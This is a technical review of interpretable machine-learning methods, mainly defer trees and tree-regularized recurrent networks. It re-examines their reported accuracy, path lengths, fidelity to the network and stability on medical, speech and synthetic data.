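An ensemble can be converted into a single tree that gives exactly the same answers, but Heile and colleagues note that such trees often have too many leaves to read. They propose a compromise called the multistage defer tree, in which small trees answer most cases and pass the rest to a black box.

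Each leaf in a defer tree holds either an answer or the instruction "defer". With two trees, T₁ and T₂, and a black box B, the prediction for an input x is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} T_1(x) & \text{if } T_1 \text{ answers} \\ T_2(x) & \text{if } T_1 \text{ defers and } T_2 \text{ answers} \\ B(x) & \text{if both defer} \end{cases}$$

Their bike rental example has this form. Two leaves of the first tree send cases to the second, and three leaves of the second send cases to XGBoost. The two trees have 13 leaves in total.

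Training adds a penalty of one point for each mistake, τ points for each test in the trees, and η points for each case sent to the black box. Suppose 100 cases reach a leaf, η is 0.02, and the leaf's best answer would be wrong for 10 of them, a penalty of 10 points. Sending all 100 to the black box adds 2 points, plus one for each mistake it makes. Deferring is therefore better if the black box would get 5 wrong, for a total of 7 points, but worse if it would get 9 wrong, for a total of 11.

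A second tree can help even when growing the first one further isn't worthwhile. Suppose two leaves defer and the same three tests would decide the cases in both. Putting the tests under each leaf adds 6τ, but a second tree that handles both groups adds only 3τ.

Training each new model only on the deferred cases would create a serious risk that the method sends cases to the black box merely because the black box has memorized their training labels. Heile and colleagues therefore keep the other cases in the training data and give them less weight the further they are from the deferred region.

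The table shows test accuracy when the black box could receive at most 25% of cases:

| Dataset | Single tree | Defer trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Adult income | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Bike rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
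| RL | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On every dataset but RL, 16 of the 17, the combination came within one percentage point of XGBoost alone. In a larger set of 25 datasets, deferring about 40% of cases was enough to come within two points on all of them. None of the older hybrid methods achieved this without deferring most cases. The trees also stayed readable. With up to half the cases deferred, no dataset needed more than 7.5 tests per case on average to come within two points.

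A quarter or more of cases have no explanation, which is still a lot. The final black box is also usually not much simpler than the original. On the bike data, it needs only about 6% fewer tests per deferred case.

*Interpret When Possible* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) routes cases by their distance from the decision boundary, so the user can change the share that goes to the black box without retraining. The paper describes its tree as compact, but Heile and colleagues say such trees have 100 to 1,000 leaves.

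### The reply from tree regularization

Doshi-Velez and her colleagues, who invented tree regularization, have a reply to this dilemma. The network should still outperform a small tree on the cases that the tree handles badly, and deploying only the tree would lose that advantage. Meanwhile, the tree still describes most of what the network does.

The reply is reasonable if the tree serves as a summary of the network. It is weaker if a doctor wants the reason for one patient's prediction, because whenever the network improves on the tree's answer, the tree gives a wrong account of the network. A defer tree avoids such false explanations because it either makes the decision by tests that the doctor can follow or openly passes the patient on. With a tree-regularized network, the doctor would have to run both models and compare their answers to find the patients for whom the explanation fails.

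The case for keeping the network is stronger when the data don't fit neatly into a table. In the signal-and-noise problem, the tree received only the current time step, so even the best possible tree would have lacked information about earlier steps. The alternative is to give the tree summaries of the past, such as the change in blood pressure over six hours. Rudin recommends this kind of feature work. In a project on New York's electrical grid, it improved predictions more than changing the algorithm, which made a difference of at most 1%.

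Heile and colleagues did not include tree-regularized networks in their comparisons, so it is unclear which approach is more accurate when the trees are equally easy to read.

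## How accurate tree-regularized networks are

Wu and colleagues compared tree-regularized networks with directly trained trees and with networks under L1 and L2 penalties. They report that the tree-regularized networks have the highest AUC at short average path lengths (APLs). Their tables show that a moderate penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, and that the resulting networks often beat a large directly trained tree. The evidence is much weaker for small trees, partly because the path lengths reported in the papers don't match the trees printed there.

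### Four tasks and a recurrent network

All four tasks use sequences, and the target network makes a prediction at every step.

| Task | Sequences | Average steps | Features per step | Yes-or-no outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signal and noise | 100 | 50 | 14 | 1 |
| Sepsis (hourly records) | 11,786 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| HIV (a step every 4–6 months) | 53,236 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| TIMIT speech | 6,303 | 614 | 26 | 1 |

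On TIMIT, the network has to detect stop consonants such as "b" and "g", which briefly block the flow of air.

Both papers give the size of the sepsis test set as 294 patients. This is almost certainly a misprint for 2,947, the number left after setting aside 7,070 patients for training and 1,769 for validation. If one test patient in ten died and the network made one prediction per patient, an AUC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.06 with 294 patients, as large as many of the claimed gains. With 2,947 patients, it would be about 0.02.

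The target network is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from step to step. At each step it computes a candidate value h̃ for every number in the state, and an update gate z between 0 and 1 decides how much of the old value to replace:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

If the old value is 0.2, the candidate is 0.8 and the gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.35. A second gate controls how much the old state influences the candidate. The prediction is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the state, so it can depend on every step so far. Both the extracted trees and the directly trained ones receive only the current step.

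### The claimed gains

Wu and colleagues plotted AUC against APL for many penalty strengths and summarized the advantage over L1 and L2 as follows:

| Task | APL | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| TIMIT | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, poor adherence | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |

In the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues report a gain of 0.05 to 0.15 for sepsis and TIMIT together, at APLs of 20 to 30. That APL range can't apply to every sepsis outcome, because the plot for mechanical ventilation ends at an APL of about 12.5.

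These gains are hard to check. The supplement to the first paper has tables of results, but none includes a network with an L1 or L2 penalty, so the plots are the only evidence for that half of the claim. Each table also includes only one directly trained tree, which is large. The tables therefore can't show which method is most accurate at a given short APL, though they show how quickly accuracy falls as the penalty grows.

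### Results for the synthetic and speech data

These two tasks have a single output, so each printed APL describes one tree.

| Model | Synthetic AUC | Synthetic APL | TIMIT AUC | TIMIT APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly trained tree | 0.921 | 29.4 | 0.867 | 59.2 |
| Network, no penalty | 0.934 | 37.1 | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| Network, moderate penalty | 0.944 | 22.5 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Network, strong penalty | 0.906 | 9.1 | 0.863 | 25.1 |
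| Network, very strong penalty | 0.828 | 3.4 | 0.708 | 17.2 |

(The strengths are 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 for the synthetic data and 500, 700 and 1,000 for TIMIT.)

On TIMIT, the moderately penalized network has a higher AUC than the directly trained tree at less than half the APL. With a slightly stronger penalty, the network's AUC is no longer higher than the tree's, and at an APL of 9.0 it is 0.509, barely better than guessing. On the synthetic data, a moderate penalty improves the network's AUC, probably because the unpenalized network overfits its 100 sequences.

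### Results for the medical data

For sepsis, the printed APL is the sum over five extracted trees, one per outcome.

| Model | Death in hospital | Ventilation | Maximum vasopressor | Summed APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly trained trees | 0.702 | 0.851 | 0.743 | 76.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.698 | 0.824 | 0.739 | 32.5 |
| Network, 5 units, no penalty | 0.736 | 0.880 | 0.786 | 45.4 |
| Network, 100 units, no penalty | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.798 | 94.2 |
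| 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.736 | 0.881 | 0.799 | 61.0 |
| 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.723 | 0.834 | 0.762 | 48.2 |
| 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 0.653 | 26.1 |
| 100 units, λ = 8,000 | 0.530 | 0.503 | 0.506 | 13.4 |

At λ = 70, the summed APL falls by a third with no loss of accuracy, and the network beats the directly trained trees on every outcome. At λ = 5,000, the network is worse than those trees on every outcome, and at λ = 8,000 its predictions are close to guessing.

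The table also contains two simple baselines that Wu and colleagues left out of their plots. One, a network with five hidden units and no penalty, did better on this task than the 100-unit network with a tree penalty of λ = 2,000. It has a higher AUC on all three outcomes and a slightly shorter summed APL.

The other is logistic regression, which has one sigmoid unit per outcome and no memory. Its summed APL lies between those of the networks at λ = 5,000 and λ = 2,000. Linear interpolation between those two networks gives AUCs of about 0.67, 0.72 and 0.68 at the same APL, all lower than those of logistic regression. A person can also work through a logistic regression directly, with 35 multiplications, without a tree to approximate it.

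Small networks also did well on speech. On TIMIT, a GRU with one hidden unit has an AUC of 0.917 at an APL of 42.6, compared with 0.891 at 40.1 for a tree-regularized network with 75 units. However, shrinking the network can't replace the penalty when short paths are needed, because even the one-unit network has an APL above 40.

The HIV results favour tree regularization more clearly:

| Model | Adherence | Death | Low CD4 count | Therapy success | Summed APL |
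|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly trained trees | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.594 | 0.629 | 62.2 |
| Network, 5 units, no penalty | 0.646 | 0.681 | 0.670 | 0.683 | 58.3 |
| 100 units, λ = 300 | 0.725 | 0.818 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 54.1 |
| 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.758 | 0.614 | 0.635 | 23.9 |

At λ = 300, the tree-regularized network beats the directly trained trees on all four outcomes and the small network on three. At λ = 5,000, it has well under half the summed APL of the directly trained trees and about the same accuracy, except on adherence. The summed APLs can't cover all 15 outcomes, because the plotted APLs for low CD4 count start at around 10 and 15 such trees would exceed every total in the table. The sums probably cover only the four or five outcomes that Wu and colleagues show.

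### Path lengths that don't match the trees

The table lists synthetic APLs of up to 37, well above the limit of 14 tests per path. The sepsis results have a similar problem. Wu and colleagues print four of the five trees for a 100-unit network at λ = 2,000, with the number of inputs at every leaf, and these counts give APLs of 3.1, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.2. For the five APLs to add up to the 48.2 in the table, the missing tree's APL would have to be almost 40.

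One explanation fits the sepsis numbers well. The software that grew the trees, scikit-learn, gives every node a number, starting with 0 at the top and finishing each left branch before it starts on the right. If a program averaged the numbers of the leaves instead of their depths, it would produce much larger values:

| Tree at λ = 2,000 | Average tests per input | Average leaf number |
|---|---|---|
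| Death in hospital | 3.1 | 17.2 |
| Death within 90 days | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| Ventilation | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Maximum vasopressor | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| Sum of the four | 8.4 | 36.8 |

The fifth tree, for the median vasopressor dose, would then need an average leaf number of 11.4, which is quite plausible. The values for the synthetic data would no longer be impossible either, since a tree with 14 features can have far more than 37 nodes.

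This is an inference from the printed numbers, and neither paper describes such a calculation. It also doesn't resolve every discrepancy. The three-test synthetic tree at λ = 1,000 has an average leaf number of 2.3, but the table lists 22.5 at λ = 7,000 for a network of slightly different size. Wu and colleagues released their code, so other researchers can check which quantity it computes.

Wu and colleagues concede that on TIMIT they could only reduce the APL from 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy, and that a tree with an APL of 30 is not interpretable. But if the explanation is right, the speech trees may be much easier to use than the paper suggests, because a balanced tree in which every input takes five tests has an average leaf number of 33.5.

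The leaf number is a poor measure of how much work it takes to use a tree. In the tree for the maximum vasopressor dose, 91,234 of the 100,852 inputs reach a leaf after one test, and that leaf is number 8. If the two sides of the first test were swapped, it would be number 1, but the tree would be no easier to use. Trees compared "at the same APL" would then not take equal work to use. If training used the same calculation, the penalty didn't measure path length either.

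### The network's accuracy and the tree's accuracy

Another problem with the plots is that each point for a tree-regularized network combines the network's AUC with the APL of the extracted tree, whereas for a directly trained tree both numbers describe the same model. A doctor who works through the extracted tree gets the tree's answer, which may be less accurate than the network's.

In the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues check this on one task, predicting vasopressor use in sepsis patients. They plot the AUC of the network, of its extracted tree and of trees that CART grew from the true labels. The network and its extracted tree performed more alike with a strong penalty than with a weak one. The extracted trees also had a higher AUC than those trained on the true labels at short APLs, especially in the middle of the range.

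This is the most relevant evidence for anyone who plans to use the tree by itself, and it agrees with what Craven and Shavlik found in 1996. But it covers only one outcome, and the paper gives no table of the AUCs. The legend also labels the network as feedforward, without a GRU's memory. If that label is correct, the check doesn't show how much accuracy a tree loses when only the network can use earlier steps.

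An outside result suggests that the tree can be substantially less accurate than the network. In *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, Ren and colleagues used the path-length penalty on a standard model of the New England power grid, and their network was 95% accurate while the tree was 90% accurate.

### How good a small direct tree can be

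The directly trained trees in the comparison may be less accurate than they could be. Wu and colleagues varied the trees' size by changing the minimum number of inputs per leaf. For the synthetic task, they published the probabilities that generate the data, so we can calculate how well a small tree could do.

In the long run, the signal process is in its first state 29.4% of the time and in each of the other four 17.6% of the time. Each state switches certain features on with a probability of one half and leaves the rest off. The following tree uses this information, and each leaf gives the probability that the right answer is "yes":

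```
feature 0 on?
  no:  0%                               50.0% of inputs
  yes: feature 3 on?
         yes: feature 4 on?
                yes: 0%                  2.2%
                no:  77%                 9.6%
         no:  feature 4 on?
                yes: 0%                  6.6%
                no:  feature 5 on?
                       yes: 0%           4.4%
                       no:  feature 6 on?
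                              yes: 0%    4.4%
                              no:  32%  22.8%
```

If ties count as half, the true "yes" cases that reach the 77% leaf, which are half of the total, rank above 98.7% of the "no" cases. The other half reach the 32% leaf and rank above 88.4% of them. The AUC is the average of these two figures, 0.935. The APL is 2.6.

In the table, the tree-regularized network has an AUC of only 0.906 at an APL of 9.1. The small tree is better even if the printed APLs are really leaf numbers, because its average leaf number is 4.4. CART should be able to find a similar tree, since each test separates the cases fairly well by itself and there are 5,000 training inputs. The tree in the table probably did worse because it also split on noise.

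Wu and colleagues write that directly trained trees could not combine high accuracy with low complexity on any task. For the synthetic task, this is true only of the trees they tried. The calculation also shows that a network can gain little from its memory on this task. The best GRU in the table has an AUC of 0.950, which is 0.015 higher than that of a tree that sees only the current step.

The calculation doesn't carry over to the medical or speech data, where the true process is unknown and the past may be more informative.

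### Correcting a hidden Markov model

Wu and colleagues also tried using the network only to correct a simpler model, a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM assumes that each step belongs to one of a fixed number of hidden states. It learns how likely each state is to follow another and what the data look like in each state. It then estimates the probability of each state from the features so far, and a logistic regression turns these probabilities into a prediction. A doctor can inspect the states one by one, for example by looking at the typical vital signs in each.

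In the hybrid, a GRU learns to correct the HMM's errors, and the two train together. The program extracts a tree only from the GRU's part and penalizes that tree. An APL of zero therefore means the HMM makes the predictions alone.

| Task | HMM alone | Hybrid | Tree-regularized GRU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.936 | 0.956 at APL 2.7 | 0.828 at APL 3.4 |
| TIMIT | 0.919 | 0.929 at APL 10.1 | 0.509 at APL 9.0 |
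| Sepsis, ventilation | 0.81 | 0.88 at summed APL 27.8 | 0.675 at summed APL 26.1 |

The hybrid is far more accurate than a tree-regularized GRU alone at a similar APL. But on the synthetic and speech data, nearly all of that advantage comes from the HMM, and the GRU adds only 0.01 to 0.02. The synthetic task is an easy case because a five-state HMM generated the data. The GRU seems most useful for ventilation, where it adds about 0.07.

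For ventilation, Wu and colleagues write that the hybrid needs an APL of 28 to reach an AUC of 0.88, while the GRU alone needs an APL of 60. Both APLs are sums over the five sepsis outcomes, since the plot for ventilation alone ends at an APL of 10.

The comparison also leaves out the work of running the HMM. With 50 hidden states, updating the state probabilities takes 2,500 multiplications at every step, before the model uses the new measurements. A person can inspect such a model but can't simulate it by hand, so the hybrid lacks the property the penalty was meant to provide.

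The hybrid's HIV results look unreliable. Five of its seven AUCs for low CD4 count match, to four decimal places, the ventilation AUCs at the same penalty strengths in the sepsis table. The most likely reason is a copying error.

### Missing comparisons and replication

Wu and colleagues compared their networks only with CART, so the most important missing baseline is an optimal sparse tree. The directly trained trees also received no summaries of earlier steps, so comparing a GRU with a tree partly measures the value of knowing the patient's history.

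Another useful test would be to extract a tree of limited size from the network trained without the penalty. If that tree were as accurate as a tree of the same size from a tree-regularized network, someone who only wanted the tree would have no reason to add the penalty.

No one seems to have independently rerun the original four tasks. Outside groups have tried the method on other data with mixed results. The power-grid researchers got the penalty to work, while Schaaf and colleagues could not get the APL to fall on several of their datasets. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models*, by the method's inventors, reports that the accuracy of even a single estimator network was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so another group's failure could easily be due to tuning.

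The sepsis experiment would be the easiest to repeat, because the patient records come from the public database MIMIC-III. Researchers repeating it could count the tests on each path directly and report the accuracy of the extracted trees next to that of the networks.

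## How far the extracted tree matches the network

An extracted tree can only explain a network if it usually gives the same answers. Wu and colleagues measured fidelity on test data for the twelve outputs in their first paper:

| Task | Output | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | "yes" or "no" | 87.6% |
| Sepsis | Death in hospital | 81.4% |
| Sepsis | Death within 90 days | 88.5% |
| Sepsis | Ventilation | 90.1% |
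| Sepsis | Median vasopressor | 91.7% |
| Sepsis | Maximum vasopressor | 92.6% |
| HIV | Low CD4 count | 84.3% |
| HIV | Therapy success | 87.6% |
| HIV | Death | 93.2% |
| HIV | Poor adherence | 90.1% |
| HIV | Onset of AIDS | 93.4% |
| TIMIT speech | Stop consonant | 84.8% |

The paper summarizes the tree and the network as agreeing on about 85–90% of test examples. The average is 88.8%, but only three of the twelve outputs fall within that range. Six are above it, two of them only slightly, and three are below. For death in hospital, the tree and the network disagree on almost one prediction in five.

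Regional trees matched their networks about equally well. Wu and colleagues report fidelities of 89.2% for the bank data, 88.1% for the telescope data, 91.0% for incomes, 87.6% for wine, 90.0% for sepsis and 89.7% for HIV. They proposed regions partly for users who need a fidelity of 95% and can't get it from one small tree, but none of these figures reaches 95%.

These percentages are hard to judge without the size of the tree and the strength of the penalty, which Wu and colleagues don't list beside them. A strong penalty can raise fidelity while lowering the network's accuracy, as it did in the power-grid experiments.

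### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Suppose a network is right about 850 of 1,000 patients and its tree agrees with it on 900. If the network is right about all 100 disputed patients, the tree is right about only 750. If the network is wrong about all of them, the tree is right about 950. For yes-or-no answers, a network with accuracy a and fidelity f therefore gives

$$a - (1 - f) \;\le\; \text{tree accuracy} \;\le\; a + (1 - f)$$

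With network accuracy a = 0.85 and fidelity f = 0.90, the tree's accuracy lies between 0.75 and 0.95. The upper limit would be lower if the network made fewer mistakes than there are disagreements, because the tree can only correct mistakes that the network makes. This range is wider than most of the accuracy differences between the methods, and only the true labels can narrow it.

A model can match a network's predictions closely and still predict real outcomes worse than a model of the same kind fitted directly to the data. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example with linear models instead of trees. A network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, meaning it accounted for 87% of the variation. A linear model fitted to the network's predictions matched them with an R² of 0.92, but it accounted for only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 78% for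 a linear model fitted directly to the costs.

This doesn't carry over directly to trees. Given enough data, fitting a linear model to the true values by least squares gives the best linear model, so one fitted to a network can at most equal it. CART isn't guaranteed to find the best tree, and extracted trees have outperformed directly trained ones in both Craven and Shavlik's experiments and the vasopressor comparison.

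The size of Eshbaugh's gap is also odd. With enough data, it could only come from network errors that a linear formula could correct, and correcting them would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. An R² of 0.98 would be remarkably high for predicting medical bills, so part of the gap may come from the fitting procedure or a small test set.

### Comparison with a constant answer

If a network answers "no" for 95 of 100 patients, a tree that always answers "no" has a fidelity of 95%. Wu and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it can be calculated for the sepsis data because the top node of each printed tree gives the network's answers on all 100,852 reference inputs. A constant answer would match the network on 98.4% of these inputs for the maximum vasopressor dose, 93.6% for death within 90 days and 85.1% for ventilation. The trees' reported fidelities are 92.6%, 88.5% and 90.1%,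 so a constant answer seems to do better than the tree for the first two outputs.

That comparison isn't fair, because the printed trees come from networks with 100 units and the fidelities from networks with 50. The counts in the trees also appear to cover training patients, whereas the fidelities are for test patients. So the figures don't show that the trees were worse than a constant prediction. But we can't tell whether a fidelity of 93% is good without knowing how often a constant prediction would match the same networks on the test patients.

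The printed trees allow a fairer comparison, since their leaves also show how often the network gave each answer. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a suitable measure, which compares an explanation's mismatch with that of a constant prediction. Burger applies it to probabilities. For yes-or-no answers, it becomes

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of inputs where the tree disagrees with the network}}{\text{share of inputs where a constant answer disagrees}}$$

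A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the tree does no better than the constant. For the maximum vasopressor dose, the constant disagrees with the network on 1,609 inputs and the tree on 1,000, so the skill is 1 − 1,000/1,609 = 0.38. The same counts for all four printed trees give:

| Output | Constant answer agrees | Tree agrees | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 65.0% | 97.6% | 0.93 |
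| Death within 90 days | 93.6% | 97.9% | 0.67 |
| Ventilation | 85.1% | 98.0% | 0.87 |
| Maximum vasopressor | 98.4% | 99.0% | 0.38 |

This result is much more favorable to the method than the raw comparison. All four trees beat the constant, three of them by a wide margin. But ranking the trees by skill nearly reverses their ranking by fidelity. The vasopressor tree agrees with its network most often but has the lowest skill, while the tree for death in hospital agrees least often but has the highest.

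The trees in this table also have much higher fidelity to their networks than the 81% to 93% reported on test data. Overfitting is unlikely to explain a gap of up to 16 percentage points, because every leaf holds at least 1,000 inputs. The networks used for the reported test figures probably had a weaker penalty.

Some regional trees have little skill. Among sepsis patients with low organ-failure scores, the tree for sedation uses up to three tests and matches the network on 93.4% of inputs. Always giving the more common answer would match the network on 92.2%, so the tree's skill is 0.15. The tree for patients with high scores matches the network on every input, although the network's answers for them are split almost evenly. Averaging the results for the two groups would hide this difference.

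A directly trained tree would be a tougher baseline than a constant. Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs must agree on at least 80%, even if they are unrelated. If a directly trained tree matched the network on 87% of inputs, a fidelity of 89% would be weak evidence that the extracted tree had captured anything specific to that network.

Rounding predictions to "yes" or "no" hides another kind of mismatch. Burger points out that predicted risks of 51% and 99% both count as "yes". For a rare outcome, a network and its tree might both give every patient a risk below 50%. Their fidelity would then be 100%, even if the network ranked patients by risk very well and the tree gave them all the same risk. Wu and colleagues judge accuracy by AUC, which depends entirely on ranking, but their fidelity figures don't show whether the tree ranks patients as the network does.

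### Disagreement as a warning

Wu and colleagues want the network to depart from the tree on hard examples, so they call a fidelity of 1, or perfect agreement, "in some sense" undesirable. They also point out that comparing the two models' answers always shows which predictions the tree covers, so a hospital could take more care when the answers differ.

The check takes little computation and needs no true labels. It also partly answers Rudin's objection that users can't tell where an explanation is wrong, because they can see where it gives the wrong output. It is less clear whether the warnings would be useful.

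One problem with issuing a warning whenever a tree and the network disagree is that there would be many warnings. In the sepsis task, the network makes five predictions every hour, and the reported disagreement rates for the five outputs add up to 0.56 per hour. This is about eight warnings over an average record of 15 hours. Depending on how much the disagreements overlap, between 19% and 56% of hours would have at least one warning. A stronger penalty might greatly reduce the number of warnings if the close match in the printed trees holds for new patients.

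A warning that the tree and the network disagree also leaves the doctor without an explanation of the network's answer. The tree's path leads to a different answer, and the network has no path of its own for the doctor to check. For the cases it passes on, a defer tree doesn't explain the network's answer either.

When the tree and the network disagree, the doctor most needs to know which to believe. The doctor should usually follow the network if it is right about 80% of the disputed patients, but should rely on neither answer if it is right about only half of them. Wu and colleagues hope the network is usually right in these cases, and its higher AUC is some support for that, but they don't report accuracy on the disputed cases, which anyone with the test labels could calculate.

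### Agreement for different reasons

The absence of a warning doesn't mean that the tree describes how the network reached its answer. Suppose a network predicts that a patient will need intensive care if blood pressure is low or potassium is high. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have low blood pressure, and 50 of the other 700 have high potassium. The best tree with a single test is

```
blood pressure low?
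  yes: "intensive care"       300 patients
  no:  "ordinary ward"        700 patients
```

The extracted tree matches the network on 950 patients, a fidelity of 95%, and its skill is fairly good, at 0.86. But potassium doesn't appear in the tree, so a doctor who reads it would conclude that the network ignores potassium.

The two models disagree on the 50 patients with high potassium and normal blood pressure, so comparing their predictions gives a warning. Suppose that 20 of the 300 patients with low blood pressure also have high potassium. Both models predict "intensive care" for these 20, so there is no warning. A doctor who wants to know what would happen if treatment raised the blood pressure of one of these patients would follow the tree and expect the prediction to change, but the network's prediction would stay the same. Simulatability is supposed to help with this kind of question,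 yet the tree gives the wrong answer for a patient on whom the two models agree.

A second test would fix this particular tree, but in practice the minimum leaf size limits how rare a pattern the tree can show. If each leaf must hold at least 1,000 inputs, as in the sepsis experiments, a pattern that covers fewer than 500 can't by itself form the majority in any leaf, so the tree's answers will be the same with or without it.

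Average agreement can be especially misleading about the region that matters to the user. Burger trained a network to separate two interlocking half-moons, picked 50 points close to its decision boundary, and fitted a simple logistic model to the network's predictions in the area around each one. The average skill was 0.74 over the whole area but only 0.26 within 0.3 of the chosen point. Only about 4% of the test inputs fell that close, so the poor match there barely affected the average. Burger's models explained single points rather than whole networks, but an average over all patients can hide a poor match among borderline patients in the same way.

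Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared agreement on answers with agreement on reasons more directly. They gave eleven language models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". They then removed one sentence at a time to measure its effect on each model's answer. For the median pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, while the corresponding figure for the effects of removing sentences was 45%.

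The models agreed on answers partly because both were often right. For one pair, the shared variation was 66% over all questions, but only 42% or 35% among questions with the same correct answer, depending on the answer. An extracted tree learns from the network it is meant to explain, so it may match the network's reasons better than two separately trained models match each other's. The experiment still shows that researchers have to measure agreement on reasons separately from agreement on answers. For a tree, they could change one feature at a time and count how often the tree's answer and the network's change together.

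Even if a tree passed this test, the network might work differently inside, since the path-length penalty doesn't reward a tree-like internal structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that two networks can produce the same output using different internal algorithms. The difference may not matter to a doctor as long as the tree's and the network's answers also match when the inputs change, but it matters more to someone who wants to predict how the network will behave in a new situation.

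### Stability across training runs

Fidelity compares one network with its own tree, so it doesn't measure whether different training runs produce similar trees. If each run produced a different tree, it would be hard to know which one to show a doctor, even if all of them were faithful. Wu and colleagues call stability across runs crucial to building trust and report that strong penalties give nearly identical trees on both the synthetic and the sepsis data.

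On the synthetic data, seven of the ten runs gave the usual three-test tree. Two others gave that tree with extra tests on noise, which change the answer for only 54 of the 5,000 inputs. Any two of these nine trees therefore agree on at least 98.9% of the inputs.

The tenth tree, which starts with a test on noise, shows why fidelity needs a baseline. It answers "yes" 99 times and the usual tree 587 times. Because both mostly answer "no", they must agree on between 86% and 90% of the inputs, however much their "yes" answers overlap. The reported fidelity for this task, 87.6%, is in the same range. A tree with no tests, which would always answer "no", would match the usual tree on 88.3%.

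With a very weak penalty (λ = 0.01), the trees varied widely, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the lack of regularization. But the three networks they print as examples had apparently not learned the task. The right answer is "yes" for about 15% of inputs, and these networks answered "yes" to 29%, 37% and 80%. The last one must be wrong on roughly two-thirds of the inputs. The variation in their trees therefore isn't good evidence about what happens when an accurate network trains with a weak penalty.

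Higher fidelity doesn't guarantee stability either, as the Titanic experiments with L1-orthogonal regularization showed.

### Inputs unlike the reference data

All the fidelity figures come from test data that resemble the training data. This is the most favourable case, because both the penalty and the extracted tree depend on the network's predictions for the reference inputs. If no reference patient is over 80, the network can have a complicated decision boundary above that age without lengthening any of the tree's decision paths. The tree still makes a prediction for a 95-year-old, but training doesn't push the network to agree with it, and the test doesn't measure whether it does.

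A change in the mix of patients can lower fidelity even if both models stay the same. In the potassium example, suppose the hospital uses the models in a kidney ward, where 30% of patients have low blood pressure, as before, but 40% of the others have high potassium. The tree now disagrees with the network on 280 of 1,000 patients, so its fidelity falls from 95% to 72%.

If a shift makes no kind of input more than k times as common, the disagreement rate can't grow by more than a factor of k. Here the group with high potassium became 5.6 times as common, and the disagreement rate rose from 5% to 28%, the most this limit allows. With the reported fidelities of about 89%, a threefold change could mean that the tree and the network disagree on a third of patients. The disagreement rate has no such limit for inputs that never occurred in the reference data.

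Wu and colleagues don't test their trees on data that differs from the training data, so the evidence comes from other simplified models. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 on new examples from the same income range. For the lowest 10% of incomes, R² dropped to 0.29. Some of this drop could be due to the measure, because R² depends on the spread of the network's predictions as well as the mismatch, and that spread may be narrower in the low-income group.

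In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to close brackets in the right order, then simplified the internal numbers that determine which earlier brackets a model attends to. A version with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original made almost no mistakes but the simplified version often differed from it, so studying only the simplified version would have led someone to underestimate the network.

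A simplified model can also differ from the original by being more accurate. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and another simplification did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with models that complete computer code. When the models were trained on Java, the simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages. The gap tended to be larger where a prediction depended on using one particular feature precisely.

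These simplifications aren't decision trees, and Friedman and colleagues did not train the networks to be easy to simplify. Tree regularization might produce networks that stay closer to their trees on unfamiliar inputs, because a boundary that is simple on the training data may stay simple beyond it. This would be valuable, and easy to test by holding back data from one hospital or age group during training.

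*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that explanations describing a network's internal activity as a combination of learned features generally become less faithful on unfamiliar inputs. It also proves that one measure of the mismatch grows at most in proportion to the change in the network's internal activity. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, whose answers jump at each threshold.

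The usual way of growing a tree may also be a poor choice for explaining how a shift in population affects a network's predictions. *ShapShift* (2026) uses trees to explain why a network's average prediction changes between populations. Trees grown with the Gini index left more of the change unexplained than trees of the same size grown to explain it. The difference was moderate on home equity credit data and very large on diabetes data.

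Adding artificial inputs to the reference data, as TREPAN does, could make the tree match the network over a wider range, but many of these inputs may be impossible. Burger generated new records from the Adult income data by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of them broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. A tree fitted to the network on such records would use some of its few tests on impossible cases.

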